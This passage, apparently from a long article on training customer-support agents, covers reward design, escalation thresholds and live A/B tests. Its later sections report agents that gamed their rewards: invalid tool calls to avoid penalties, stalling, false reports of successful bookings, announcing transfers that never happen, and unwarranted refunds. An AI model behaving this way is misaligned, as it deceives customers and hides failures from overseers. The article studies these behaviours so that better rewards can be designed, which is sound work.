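R = min(1, 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75) + 0.16) × 0.88 × 1 = 0.82 × 0.88 ≈ 0.72.

A language model estimates p and c by comparing the eight attempts, so they aren't exact fractions. Normally, c can't exceed a separate score for how well the attempt meets the customer's need, so an agent can't earn full marks by reciting correct facts that don't answer the question.

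Without the invented claim, p would be 1 and the score would rise to 0.88. Guessing that the bank had returned the money would not have helped, since that claim isn't a target and the agent has no evidence for it. The 0.3 gives some credit to a truthful reply that includes none of the operator's facts, such as a statement that the agent can't see what happened.

The cap at 1 lets some unsupported claims go unpenalized. When an attempt includes every target and the agent has opened every necessary section, the part inside the brackets equals 1.2p and reaches the cap once p is 0.83. About one claim in six can then be unsupported without lowering the reward, unless it also breaks a rule. A larger retrieval bonus would let more unsupported claims go unpenalized. In an earlier version of the reward, doubling the bonus raised the share of answers with errors from 26.7% to 30.7%, and Stoianov and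 colleagues suggest the cap as a possible reason.

### Precision, coverage or both

The researchers trained versions of the agent with simpler rewards and compared them on 500 conversations. An answer is "flagged" if GPT-5.5, a larger language model, found an unsupported or distorted statement or a broken rule in it. "Need addressed" covers every outcome, including clarifying questions and escalations.

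| Reward | Flagged answers | Need addressed | Conversations answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage only, supported claims | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Coverage only, all claims | 82.4% | 89.4% | 81.6% |
| Both, supported claims | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Both, all claims | 39.1% | 72.6% | 81.2% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

An agent scored only on precision could do well with a short, safe reply that left part of the question unanswered, while one scored only on coverage could invent things without penalty as long as it also mentioned the operator's facts. The combined versions use the harmonic mean, 2pc/(p + c), which is low whenever either score is low. Dropping the unsupported claims from the targets reduced errors but also made the agent less likely to address the customer's need, perhaps because some of the dropped facts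 were what customers wanted to know.

Most of the later improvement came from the other terms. A retrieval bonus lowered the flagged share from 32.5% to 26.7%, and a penalty for breaking rules lowered it to 17.2%. Replacing the harmonic mean with p(0.3 + 0.7c) lowered it to 12.3%. The researchers then replaced the general rule penalty with a penalty for missing the customer's need and ten specific checks based on assessors' comments on 674 answers. The flagged share fell to 8.1%, and the share of needs addressed rose by ten percentage points.

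In all 500 test conversations, the company's old bot had failed to finish and an operator had handled the conversation. The test therefore doesn't show whether a new agent would do worse on the easier conversations that the old bot handled well. It also stops after one reply, so it can't show whether the customer's problem was solved.

### Fine-tuning on rewritten replies

A simpler idea is to remove the unsupported claims from operators' replies and fine-tune on what remains. When T-Tech tried this, the agent addressed the customer's need in only 55.2% of conversations, and GPT-5.5 flagged 23.7% of its answers. An agent fine-tuned instead on GPT-5.5's answers, after those with errors were filtered out, addressed the need in 80.4% of conversations and had 13.6% of its answers flagged.

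Tomás's reply suggests why, since little remains except an apology once the bounced payment and the new refund are removed. A rewritten reply can be polite and true yet not answer the question, and the researchers didn't check whether the rewritten replies were still useful. GPT-5.5 had worked with the same tools as the agent and knew nothing the agent couldn't look up, so the agent didn't have to average over hidden information. The filter wasn't the main reason for the difference, since an unfiltered version still addressed 78.3% of needs. The filter did make the agent answer less often, with text replies in 60.2% of conversations instead of 70.5%.

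Purdue's rewritten replies gave better results, but the evidence is mixed. Two language models judged the answers for correctness, and their average score was 3.20 out of 5 for the fine-tuned assistant and 2.87 for the original model. However, one judge slightly preferred the original. Barezi and colleagues had also turned staff actions into instructions that users could follow, which preserves more of a reply's value than deleting claims does.

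### T-Tech's live tests

The first live test ran for nine days and randomly assigned 19,118 customers to five versions. Assessors who didn't know which version they were reviewing looked for critical errors in 800 conversations from each of the three trained agents.

| Version | Automation rate | Operator time per customer, against the old bot | Conversations with critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
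| Old bot | 63.3% | – | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-5.5's answers | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Rewarded for matching operators' templates | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| Final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The agent trained with the final reward did better than the fine-tuned one, although it had addressed fewer needs in the offline test. Assessors also found unsupported claims in 0.6% of its answers, compared with 5.0% for the fine-tuned agent. These results matter because the assessors were people, whereas GPT-5.5 had judged the offline test and helped to train both agents.

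The company then compared this agent with the old bot in an eight-day A/B test, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The automation rate rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and operator time per customer fell by 30.4%. The share of conversations that went to an operator fell by almost half, but operator time averaged over all conversations fell by only about a third. The conversations that still reached an operator therefore took about a quarter longer on average, probably because the easier ones no longer reached an operator.

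Repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% with the old bot to 28.9% with the new agent, so it is unlikely that the agent was just closing more unsolved cases. The advantage shrank from 5.2 points at 48 hours to 2.9 points at five days, so some customers may just have come back later. Assessors found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's reviewed conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's. In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, 0.7% contained a critical error. Customers rated the new agent slightly lower, at 4.38 compared with 4.45, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

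The A/B test compared the whole system, including the new knowledge base, the tools and the trained model, with an old bot that followed a fixed decision tree. The nine-day trial gives a better idea of what training contributed. GPT-5.5 wasn't trained on operators' replies but automated about as many conversations as the final agent, so most of the gain over the old bot didn't require the special reward. The reward let T-Tech reach a similar level with a model it could run itself. Operators' replies may have helped GPT-5.5 too, by exposing gaps in the knowledge base and tools, but no version in the trial used the earlier knowledge base, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

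All these results come from one product in one language. Other products may have rules that change faster or problems that require an agent to take action. T-Tech monitored the agent for about five weeks after launch, and the weekly automation rate stayed between 84% and 88%, but there was no comparison group by then.

### The agent that sounded more like an operator

One version of the agent in the nine-day trial learned to match templates of good operator replies. The researchers had sorted conversations into 15 common situations and written a template for each, with placeholders for details such as dates and bonus amounts. This version beat the final agent in 74.2% of non-tied offline comparisons, but it automated only 78.6% of live conversations, compared with 84.4% for the final agent.

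It won offline because the evaluation rewarded what it had been trained to do. The judge checked whether an answer matched the template's content, order and tone, and a separate part of the reward covered whether the customer's details were correct. The judge agreed reasonably well with human reviewers on which of two answers was better (a kappa of 0.63), so it wasn't simply mistaken by its own standard.

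The researchers didn't establish why it automated less. In the 500-conversation test, it answered in text less often than the other version (78.2% of the time, compared with 88.9%), and GPT-5.5 flagged more of its answers (23.5%, compared with 8.6%). Both differences could send more customers to an operator. The two versions addressed the customer's need about equally often, so that measure doesn't explain the gap. Their rewards also differed in several ways besides the templates, including the treatment of precision and the ten specific checks, so the trial doesn't prove that imitating operators' style caused the harm.

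## Training the agent to decide when to escalate

Handing Marta to Tomás was the best thing the agent did for her, but an agent can seldom learn when to escalate from operators' replies. Deciding when to escalate is a separate skill from writing good replies, and an agent that writes well may still send replies it should have held back. Even a weaker agent can be fairly safe if it reliably escalates the cases it would get wrong.

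### The cost threshold

Let p be the chance that the agent's next action is right, c_l the cost of an operator's time and c_w the cost of a wrong action. If a right action costs nothing, acting costs (1 − p)c_w on average, while escalating always costs c_l. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p)c_w, or p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost if the agent's estimates of p are accurate.

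Suppose an escalation costs the shoe shop €6 and a wrong action costs it €40 in repeat contacts, refunds and lost customers. The threshold is 1 − 6/40 = 0.85.

| Chance that the agent is right | Average cost of acting | Cost of escalating | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | €12 | €6 | Escalate |
| 0.85 | €6 | €6 | No difference |
| 0.95 | €2 | €6 | Act |

The threshold depends on the action. If quoting the wrong opening hours costs €8, the agent should answer whenever it has at least a 25% chance of being right. If sending money to a stranger's card costs €400, the agent should be at least 98.5% sure that it is right before acting.

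The agent has only an estimate of p. If the estimate is always 0.10 too high, the agent escalates only when the true chance is below 0.75. It then acts on a case with a true chance of 0.80, at an average cost of €8 instead of the €6 cost of escalating. If the estimate is always 0.10 too low, the agent escalates everything below 0.95, and pays €6 for a case with a true chance of 0.90 that would have cost €4 on average if it had acted. A bias of μ moves the effective threshold to 0.85 − μ, and the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

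Which bias costs more depends on the shop's traffic. Suppose 300 conversations have a true chance of success between 0.75 and 0.85, and 900 between 0.85 and 0.95, spread evenly within each band. Each misplaced conversation wastes €2 on average, so an overconfident agent that keeps the 300 wastes €600, and an underconfident one that escalates the 900 wastes €1,800. The shop will probably notice the underconfidence first, because it adds 900 conversations to the operators' queue, while many of the overconfident agent's failures will go unseen.

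### When the operator may be wrong too

The simple threshold assumes the operator is always right. If the operator is right with probability h, escalating costs c_l + (1 − h)c_w, and the agent should escalate when p < h − c_l/c_w. If operators are right 95% of the time, the shop's threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.80.

Researchers studied this comparison for years before anyone applied it to language models. From the 1950s, C. K. Chow studied programs that could decline to classify a case, and later work on "rejection learning" attached the same fixed penalty to every refusal. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with one for the errors the human would make, and called the result learning to defer. In their example, a model has low confidence on a rare type of melanoma, but the doctor is even worse at spotting it, so the model should answer anyway.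 They proved that the two approaches are equivalent when the human's expected error is the same for every case.

Madras and colleagues tested the idea on criminal-justice and health-insurance records, with a second program standing in for the human. In one test, this simulated expert had extra information but was unreliable for one group of people and less accurate overall than the model. The best combination of the two still outperformed either alone, because the model learned to defer mainly where the expert was reliable. Escalation can therefore still help a company whose operators are less accurate on average than its agent.

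A practical training method came from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They treat "defer" as one more answer that the model can choose, and train it with the loss

−log P(correct answer) − 1[human was right] × log P(defer).

The first term of the loss rewards the model for giving the correct answer a high probability. The second rewards it for giving "defer" a high probability, but only when the human was right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a model that minimises this loss defers exactly when the human is at least as likely as the model to be right. The same framework can include a penalty for using the human's time.

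The method needs both the correct answer and the human's answer for each training case. A support company has operators' answers only for escalated conversations, and often has no confirmed correct answer even for those. It would also have to give operators a sample of the closed conversations, much as it does in an audit.

### Eight models and their default thresholds

Language models already choose when to escalate, even without being trained to. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this behaviour in eight models from four families. They used records of real human decisions, none from customer support: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. They used a fifth dataset, on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, as a side check.

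Each model first predicted what the human had decided. It usually also received a hint with an accuracy figure, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy, and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

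| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% even at a hinted accuracy of 100%. At the other extreme, an agent with GPT-5-mini's threshold would act on a reply with a 60% chance of being right, which would cost the shoe shop €16 on average instead of €6.

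The prompts in this test didn't include any costs, so none of these defaults is wrong. But a company that switches models risks changing its escalation policy by accident. Replacing Qwen3.5-9B with the larger Qwen model would move the threshold by 25 percentage points. Model size doesn't reliably predict caution, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

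The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also unreliable. The researchers inferred these estimates by removing the hint and finding the stated accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate. By this indirect measure, the estimates were too high in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against a true 78%, but its estimates for particular kinds of case ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. A company can correct a constant bias by moving the threshold, but a bias that changes with the topic needs a separate correction for each topic.

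### Prompting and fine-tuning

Telling models how much worse a wrong answer is than an escalation helped some more than others. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They then counted how often each model made the better choice under that ratio.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
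|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both the costs and extra reasoning to decide well when to escalate. With extra reasoning but no costs, it predicted more accurately but escalated less, so it acted on its own too often. The tests with extra reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so their results are less precise.

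The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that convert the accuracy in the hint to an error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. With a hint of 91% and a ratio of 4, the result is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, which is below 1, so the model should act. The trained model made the right choice in 98.3% to 100% of the tests, which covered six cost ratios and several ways of wording the costs. It scored 100% on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

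This near-perfect result depends on the hint. The model only had to copy a number from the prompt and do one multiplication, and the researchers used the same number to grade its choice. When they removed the hint, accuracy on the hotel and loan data fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even the 84% overstates how well the model chooses, because the tests included extreme cost ratios. At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any guess in the model's range leads to an escalation. At a ratio of 4, where the guess affects the choice, only 48% to 68% of the choices were right. The shoe shop's threshold of 85% is at the top of the model's range, so the same model would escalate nearly every conversation there, hard or easy.

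Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to apply the rule, but the company still has to supply p. One easy way to estimate it is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as a confidence score. For one model on school mathematics problems, the score was close to the true accuracy. On medical exam questions, however, when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Both figures are below a threshold of 0.85, so neither model should have acted on those answers.

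### T-Tech's critic

A record of operators' judgments of the agent's proposals is a better source of p. Borovkov and colleagues built a system for T-Tech's bank support that collects such a record in three stages, and the company can partially automate a new support process in about two weeks.

In the first stage, which lasts at least a week, the system records what operators see and do. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to predict the operator's next action.

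In the second stage, the model suggests actions to the operator. It carries out harmless steps by itself, such as opening a screen, but needs the operator's approval for "critical" actions, such as sending a message or closing the chat. The operator either accepts the suggestion or does something else. Each decision gives the company an accept-or-reject label, and each rejection also gives it a correction.

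For the third stage, the researchers trained a critic, which started as a copy of the same small model. It takes the situation and the proposed action as input and outputs "accept" or "reject". The probability of "accept" is its score. If the score reaches the threshold, the system takes the action. Otherwise an operator takes over, and the model resumes from wherever the operator leaves the case. At first an operator also has to confirm the end of every conversation, but the company drops this check when the results are good enough.

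The critic was only slightly better than the main model's own confidence. Its precision was 74.7% compared with 70.8%, and both had a recall of about 73%. A higher threshold can raise precision but interrupts operators more often.

Instead of using the cost rule, T-Tech sets that threshold so that operators would accept a target share of the automatic critical actions, for example 90%. Because the target is an average, some actions above the threshold may still be better escalated. Suppose that among 100 actions above the threshold, 80 have a 97% chance of being right and 20 have a 62% chance. The average is 90%, but at the shoe shop's costs, each of the 20 would cost an average of €15.20 to carry out and only €6 to escalate. The shop would do better to group actions by score and check the lowest group above the threshold separately. Borovkov and colleagues allow separate thresholds for actions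 of different importance, and train a separate model and critic for each group of topics. Topics with too few examples stay in the suggestion stage.

### What the corrections were worth

The accept-or-reject labels train the critic, and the corrections can improve the main model. The researchers trained models on several mixtures of corrections and ordinary logs, then tested each one on ordinary actions and on 2,500 cases where operators had rejected a suggestion.

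| Ordinary log examples | Corrections | Accuracy on ordinary actions | Accuracy on rejected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 0 | 71.25% | 14.88% |
| 170,000 | 40,000 | 71.07% | 25.72% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 69.52% | 25.74% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 59.11% | 19.96% |

Adding 40,000 corrections to 170,000 ordinary examples raised accuracy on the hard cases by almost 11 points, with hardly any loss elsewhere. Corrections alone would not have been enough, since the model did worse on both tests with only 40,000 ordinary examples. At best, the model still got three-quarters of the hard cases wrong, although the test counts any action that differs from the operator's as wrong, even when both would have worked.

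Preference training on the same feedback lowered the model's accuracy from 76.0% to 70.0% with one method and 68.7% with another. The researchers had paired each rejected suggestion with the operator's correction. They suggest that accuracy fell because the pairs came only from difficult moments, many rejected suggestions had been acceptable, and the same few substitutions recurred so often that the model could score well by favouring one common action, such as clicking a button instead of writing. Preference training taught Keeta's agent a similar shortcut, which was to transfer customers in the first turn. Neither team reports mixing its preference pairs with ordinary examples.

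### Why operators rejected suggestions

Annotators sorted 9,370 rejections from four days into seven groups and read 100 from each to find out what a rejection meant. The findings below are extrapolated from those samples to the full set.

| Reason for the rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| Model error | 43.2% |
| Operator's preference or an optional step | 37.2% |
| Something the model couldn't see or do | 6.9% |
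| Other | 12.7% |

In the second group, operators had softened the wording, added an emoji, opened an extra screen to make sure, or done the steps in another permitted order. The third group included cases where customers sent pictures, the task required a phone call, or operators knew about an outage from elsewhere. Some of the model errors may have occurred because the software had cut important messages out of the model's input. The researchers estimate that such cuts could explain up to about 26% of all rejections.

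A critic trained on these labels estimates the probability that an operator will accept an action, which is lower than the probability that the action is right. Operators accepted 50.8% of the suggested messages, compared with 86.7% of clicks and 91.7% of transfers to another operator. If 37.2% of the rejected messages were also acceptable, about 69% of all the messages were good enough to send. The critic would then escalate too often, like the underconfident agent. Giving operators a button for "fine, but I'd put it differently" would remove much of this error.

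Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, when a busy operator approves a bad suggestion. Borovkov and colleagues didn't check accepted suggestions, so we don't know how common this error is. It matters more than the first because it trains the critic to let mistakes through.

### What happened with real customers

T-Tech ran three A/B tests, with customers assigned to groups at random.

| Comparison | Customers per group | Length | Operator time per customer | Change |
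|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone, then automation with the critic | 15,500 | 7 days | 227 s → 139 s | −39% |
| Older rule-based bot, then automation with the critic | 77,000 | 32 days | 125 s → 105 s | −16% |
| Critic with an operator's final confirmation, then without | 17,000 | 7 days | 188 s → 150 s | −20% |

The researchers give the last reduction as 25%, but it is 20% when calculated from the times they report. The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. Trained reviewers scored samples of 400 chats a day for correctness, and the scores did not differ significantly from those of the comparison groups.

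The 39% is the saving over having no automation. Most large companies already have some kind of bot, so the 16% is a better guide for them. The 45% automation rate may also include unseen failures, because a session counts as automated if the system is waiting for a customer who doesn't reply in time, and anything the customer writes later opens a new session. The quality scores make a large number of these failures unlikely, but reviewers can't always tell from a chat whether a promised refund arrived, and the researchers don't report repeat contact.

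### Predicting the escalation point

Earlier researchers studied where in a conversation a person should take over, without estimating whether a particular action is right. In one such project, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the Taobao chats in which experts had marked every message that needed a human. The model based its predictions on how hard each message was to understand, how similar it was to earlier ones, and its emotional tone.

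The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 67% for clothing chats and 69% for make-up chats, compared with about 62% for the best earlier method. Removing the comparison with earlier messages lowered performance more than removing the emotion score. Repetition was apparently a better warning sign than anger, perhaps because customers repeat themselves before they get angry.

An ordinary F1 score treats a transfer one message early as a complete miss. Liu and colleagues therefore added a score that gives partial credit. A predicted transfer that comes Δ messages after the nearest marked one (or before it, if Δ is negative) earns

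exp(−Δ² / (2T²(1 − λ · sgn Δ))),

where T is the tolerance, sgn Δ is 1 for a late transfer and −1 for an early one, and λ expresses which of the two is worse. With T = 1 and λ = 0, being one message off earns 0.61 either way. With λ = 0.5, for a company that cares more about customers' patience than about operators' time, one message early earns 0.72 and one message late only 0.37. This setting does a similar job to the ratio of costs in the threshold.

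The score averages over every transfer the model predicts in a chat, although only the first would happen in a live conversation. A model that wrongly predicts a transfer at message two and correctly predicts one at message nine would get credit for the second, which the customer would never have reached. Transfer predictions are still useful as a second check on a critic, because a critic that judges one action at a time may approve several reasonable replies in a conversation that is making no progress.

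### Past escalations as the correct answer

An agent trained on a company's log of which conversations went to an operator learns to reproduce the old system's decisions. The log is still appealing as training data because it already exists, and paying experts to label thousands of chats is expensive.

Intercom did something close to this when it trained Fin's escalation model on a larger language model's decisions. According to Yarullin, one version often made better decisions than the larger model. This is possible because training on many examples can average out the larger model's random mistakes, but not its consistent ones. An A/B test provides stronger evidence, since the final version raised the resolution rate and lowered the cost per resolution by about 3%.

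Many of the consistent mistakes in a log come from the old agent's limits. Marta's agent escalated because it couldn't send money to a new card. If the shop adds that tool, the old closed-card cases will all still be labeled "escalate", and an agent trained on them will keep escalating cases it could now handle. A new agent that copied every decision from the shop's example month would also repeat all 1,200 unseen failures, yet score 100% on the log.

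Other labels reflect how the software worked at the time. In the system built by Wu and colleagues, the counters that help decide each hand-off reset when the customer changes the subject, so two almost identical messages can have opposite labels. A model trained only on the text would treat the difference as noise or learn to link it to the wording.

Staffing similarly affects which conversations were escalated. Saketos and colleagues work out the best rule when operators have a queue and every escalation makes later customers wait, and the threshold falls as the queue grows. Suppose waiting adds €4 to the cost of an escalation on Monday mornings. The shop's threshold is then 1 − 10/40 = 0.75, compared with 0.85 on a quiet afternoon. A conversation with a 0.80 chance of a right answer should therefore go to an operator on the quiet afternoon but stay with the agent on Monday morning. Both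 decisions were correct when the old system made them, but a model trained on them without the queue length gets contradictory examples. If the shop later hires more operators, the Monday labels will be out of date.

Operators' accuracy changes as well. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system uses an expert's recent results to decide whether to defer to them, and it outperformed a fixed rule in tests with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time. No comparable measurement exists for support operators, but fatigue and staff turnover could plausibly have a similar effect.

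Storing the parts of the decision separately is more reliable. The shop can replay old escalated conversations through the new agent and have operators judge the action it proposes, which gives the critic labels about the current agent. Staff can then change the costs and the queue length used to set the threshold. Fixed rules, such as sending large refunds to a person, can stay in ordinary code, so that the limit can be raised without retraining a model.

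The agent still needs new labels after launch, but it gets none when it acts on its own, because no operator checks those answers. An agent that is right 70% of the time on a topic has a 17% chance of getting its first five cases right (0.7⁵). If it then estimates its accuracy at 100%, it stops escalating that topic and receives no labels that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues saw this failure in simulations with a version of their method that used the average accuracy so far as its estimate.

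Their remedy is to use a cautious lower estimate of accuracy until there is enough evidence. With a standard 95% interval, which is less strict than theirs, 9 right answers out of 10 give a lower estimate of only about 0.60, so the shop's agent should keep escalating that topic. With 180 right out of 200, the lower estimate just reaches the threshold of 0.85. After that, the shop would still need to send a few randomly chosen cases to operators, because a later change to a tool or policy could lower the agent's accuracy without causing any escalations.

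## What an agent learns when escalation is penalised

A company that wants fewer escalations can train its agent to escalate less. The obvious way is reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for every conversation that closes without an operator and −1 for every escalation. Both outcomes are already in the log, so nobody has to read a transcript to assign the rewards.

### One point for closing, minus one for escalating

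Suppose the agent answers correctly with probability p, and a wrong answer leads to an escalation with probability d. A correct answer closes the conversation and earns +1. A wrong answer earns −1 if the customer ends up with an operator, but +1 if the customer leaves. The average reward for answering is

p + (1 − p)(1 − d) − (1 − p)d = 1 − 2(1 − p)d.

Escalating at once always earns −1. Answering never earns less on average, because (1 − p)d can't exceed 1, and it earns the same only if the agent is always wrong and every wrong answer leads to an escalation. When d = 0.4, an agent with a 10% chance of being right still earns an average of 0.28 by answering. An agent that maximises this reward therefore gains nothing by choosing to escalate any case, including a refund to a closed card.

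The agent can raise its reward by improving its accuracy, p, or by discouraging complaints, which lowers d. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.4, it earns 0.76. Raising p to 0.8 increases the reward to 0.84, while halving d to 0.2 instead increases it to 0.88. As d falls, accuracy adds less to the reward, and at d = 0 the agent earns 1 whether its answers are right or wrong.

Some kinds of wrong answer already have a low d. In the shoe shop's example month, 83% of the conversations in which the agent got stuck led to an escalation, compared with 12.5% of the plausible wrong answers. The average reward is therefore −0.67 for a stuck conversation and 0.75 for a plausible wrong answer, so training would favour replacing stuck conversations with plausible wrong answers.

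### Charging only for the errors that come to light

Using real costs looks like an improvement. With the shop's €6 for an escalation and €40 for a wrong action, the rule from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju puts the threshold at 0.85. But the shop can charge the agent only for errors it knows about. If 40% of errors come to light, the average charge for acting is (1 − p) × 0.4 × 40 = 16(1 − p). Escalating is then cheaper for the agent only when

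6 < 16(1 − p), or p < 1 − 6/16 = 0.625.

The agent now keeps every conversation with a chance of success between 0.625 and 0.85. If those chances are spread evenly, each one it keeps costs the shop €10.50 on average, €4.50 more than an operator would. The shop records only €4.20 of the €10.50, so the €4.50 loss looks like a saving of €1.80.

In general, the threshold is 1 − c_l/(d × c_w). When d is below 6/40 = 0.15, the threshold is negative and the agent never escalates, however likely it is to be wrong. Plausible wrong answers have a d of 0.125, which is in that range.

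The shop could try to compensate by charging €100 for each detected error, since 0.4 × 100 = 40. That works only while d stays at 0.4, and the agent's replies affect d.

### Behaviours that raise the reward

Several habits would lower d, or put off a transfer, without solving more problems. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Behaviour | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling | Asking for the order number again until the customer gives up | Observed in a coding agent with real users and in simulated travel bookings |
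| Confident guesses | "Your refund will arrive on Friday," with no check | Observed in simulated travel bookings, as false reports of success |
| Needless refunds | Offering money to a customer who only wanted a delivery date | Observed in a simulated service agent |
| Hiding the route to a human | Answering "Can I talk to someone?" with a link to a help page | Inferred from the reward |
| Announcing a transfer that never happens | "I'm passing you to a colleague," with no call to the transfer tool | Inferred from the reward |

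None of the experiments behind this table involved training a customer-service agent with a penalty for escalation. They give good reason to think that an agent will learn a shortcut if training rewards it, but they aren't enough to predict which shortcut a support agent would learn.

Whether an agent benefits from announcing a transfer it doesn't make depends on how the company counts transfers. If the agent loses a point only for logged transfers, it can write "I'm passing you to a colleague" without penalty. The customer may then wait until she gives up, and the conversation counts as closed. If the company rewards correct transfers but identifies them from the text, the agent can earn the reward by writing the same sentence. The automatic check in *SCOPE* has this weakness because it counts a reply as an escalation if it tells the customer that a human will be in touch, without looking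 for a ticket.

### Cursor's coding agent

The best evidence from real users comes from programming. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, trains its model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the model learned to avoid penalties.

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which its Composer model made an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. If success earns 1 and failure −1, an attempt with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than having the example discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

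Composer also started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, a problem that was harder to spot. Part of its reward depended on the code it edited, and it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Some of the questions were presumably useful, but nothing in the reward stopped the trend. Cursor's staff noticed the decline in editing through monitoring and changed the reward. Their account omits the new formula and how often either behaviour occurred.

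A support company could easily create the same gaps. If the shoe shop leaves escalated conversations out of training because an operator finished them, the agent can avoid every penalty by transferring the customer. It can also avoid penalties by stalling if the shop leaves out chats in which the customer stopped replying.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in front of real users, who are trying to get something done. I find this more convincing for programmers, who can often run the code and see that it fails, than for someone like Marta, who closed the window believing her refund was on its way. In the calculation above, d is probably higher for code than for refunds.

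*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) describes a related shortcut in simulated customer support. A telecoms agent could make partial progress either by using its own tools or by telling a simulated customer what to do. Ordinary training favoured whichever was easier, and the agent learned less about its own tools. The paper's modified training method counteracted this.

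### False success in simulated bookings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had found more serious behaviour two years earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of tasks, users wanted to book a trip but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a poor rating when the agent mentioned it.

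Within a few rounds of training, the agent learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. An escalation penalty would create a similar incentive, because a customer who hears about the error is more likely to ask for a person.

Filtering the training data only partly helped. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations with harmful replies before each round of training. The agent stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them, which the filter was worse at recognising. A support company that removes false promises from its data might likewise end up with an agent that persuades customers their problem isn't worth pursuing.

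In a separate set of therapy-style chats, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to give such replies to those users and behaved normally with everyone else. A support agent could similarly learn to stall only the customers least likely to persist, and a small random audit could easily miss it. This is speculation, but the experiment shows that a model can learn a shortcut that works on only a small minority of users.

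These results are hard to apply directly to real customers because the users were simulated. Another language model, instructed by the researchers, produced their ratings, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Users rated the agent before they could discover that they had no ticket. Real customers would often come back, so a company that penalised the agent for repeat contact would reduce the reward for lying. Cursor later saw similar but much milder avoidance with real users, although the task and the reward were different.

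### Refunds that earn high ratings

An agent can also pick up a bad habit without any change to its model. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a service agent that stored its past conversations with the customers' ratings and looked up similar ones when a new request arrived. They tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

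In a broader test, the researchers wrote the stored histories by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Leading models of the time often chose the action with the best past ratings, even when it harmed the customer or the company. Without the histories, none of the seven models did so. Telling the models to treat the histories as references instead of rules lowered the share of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

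The test used only ten requests, and its handwritten histories deliberately contained a misleading pattern. It also did not penalise escalation. But many companies show their agents past conversations as examples, and a collection of highly rated chats could make an agent too generous even without training.

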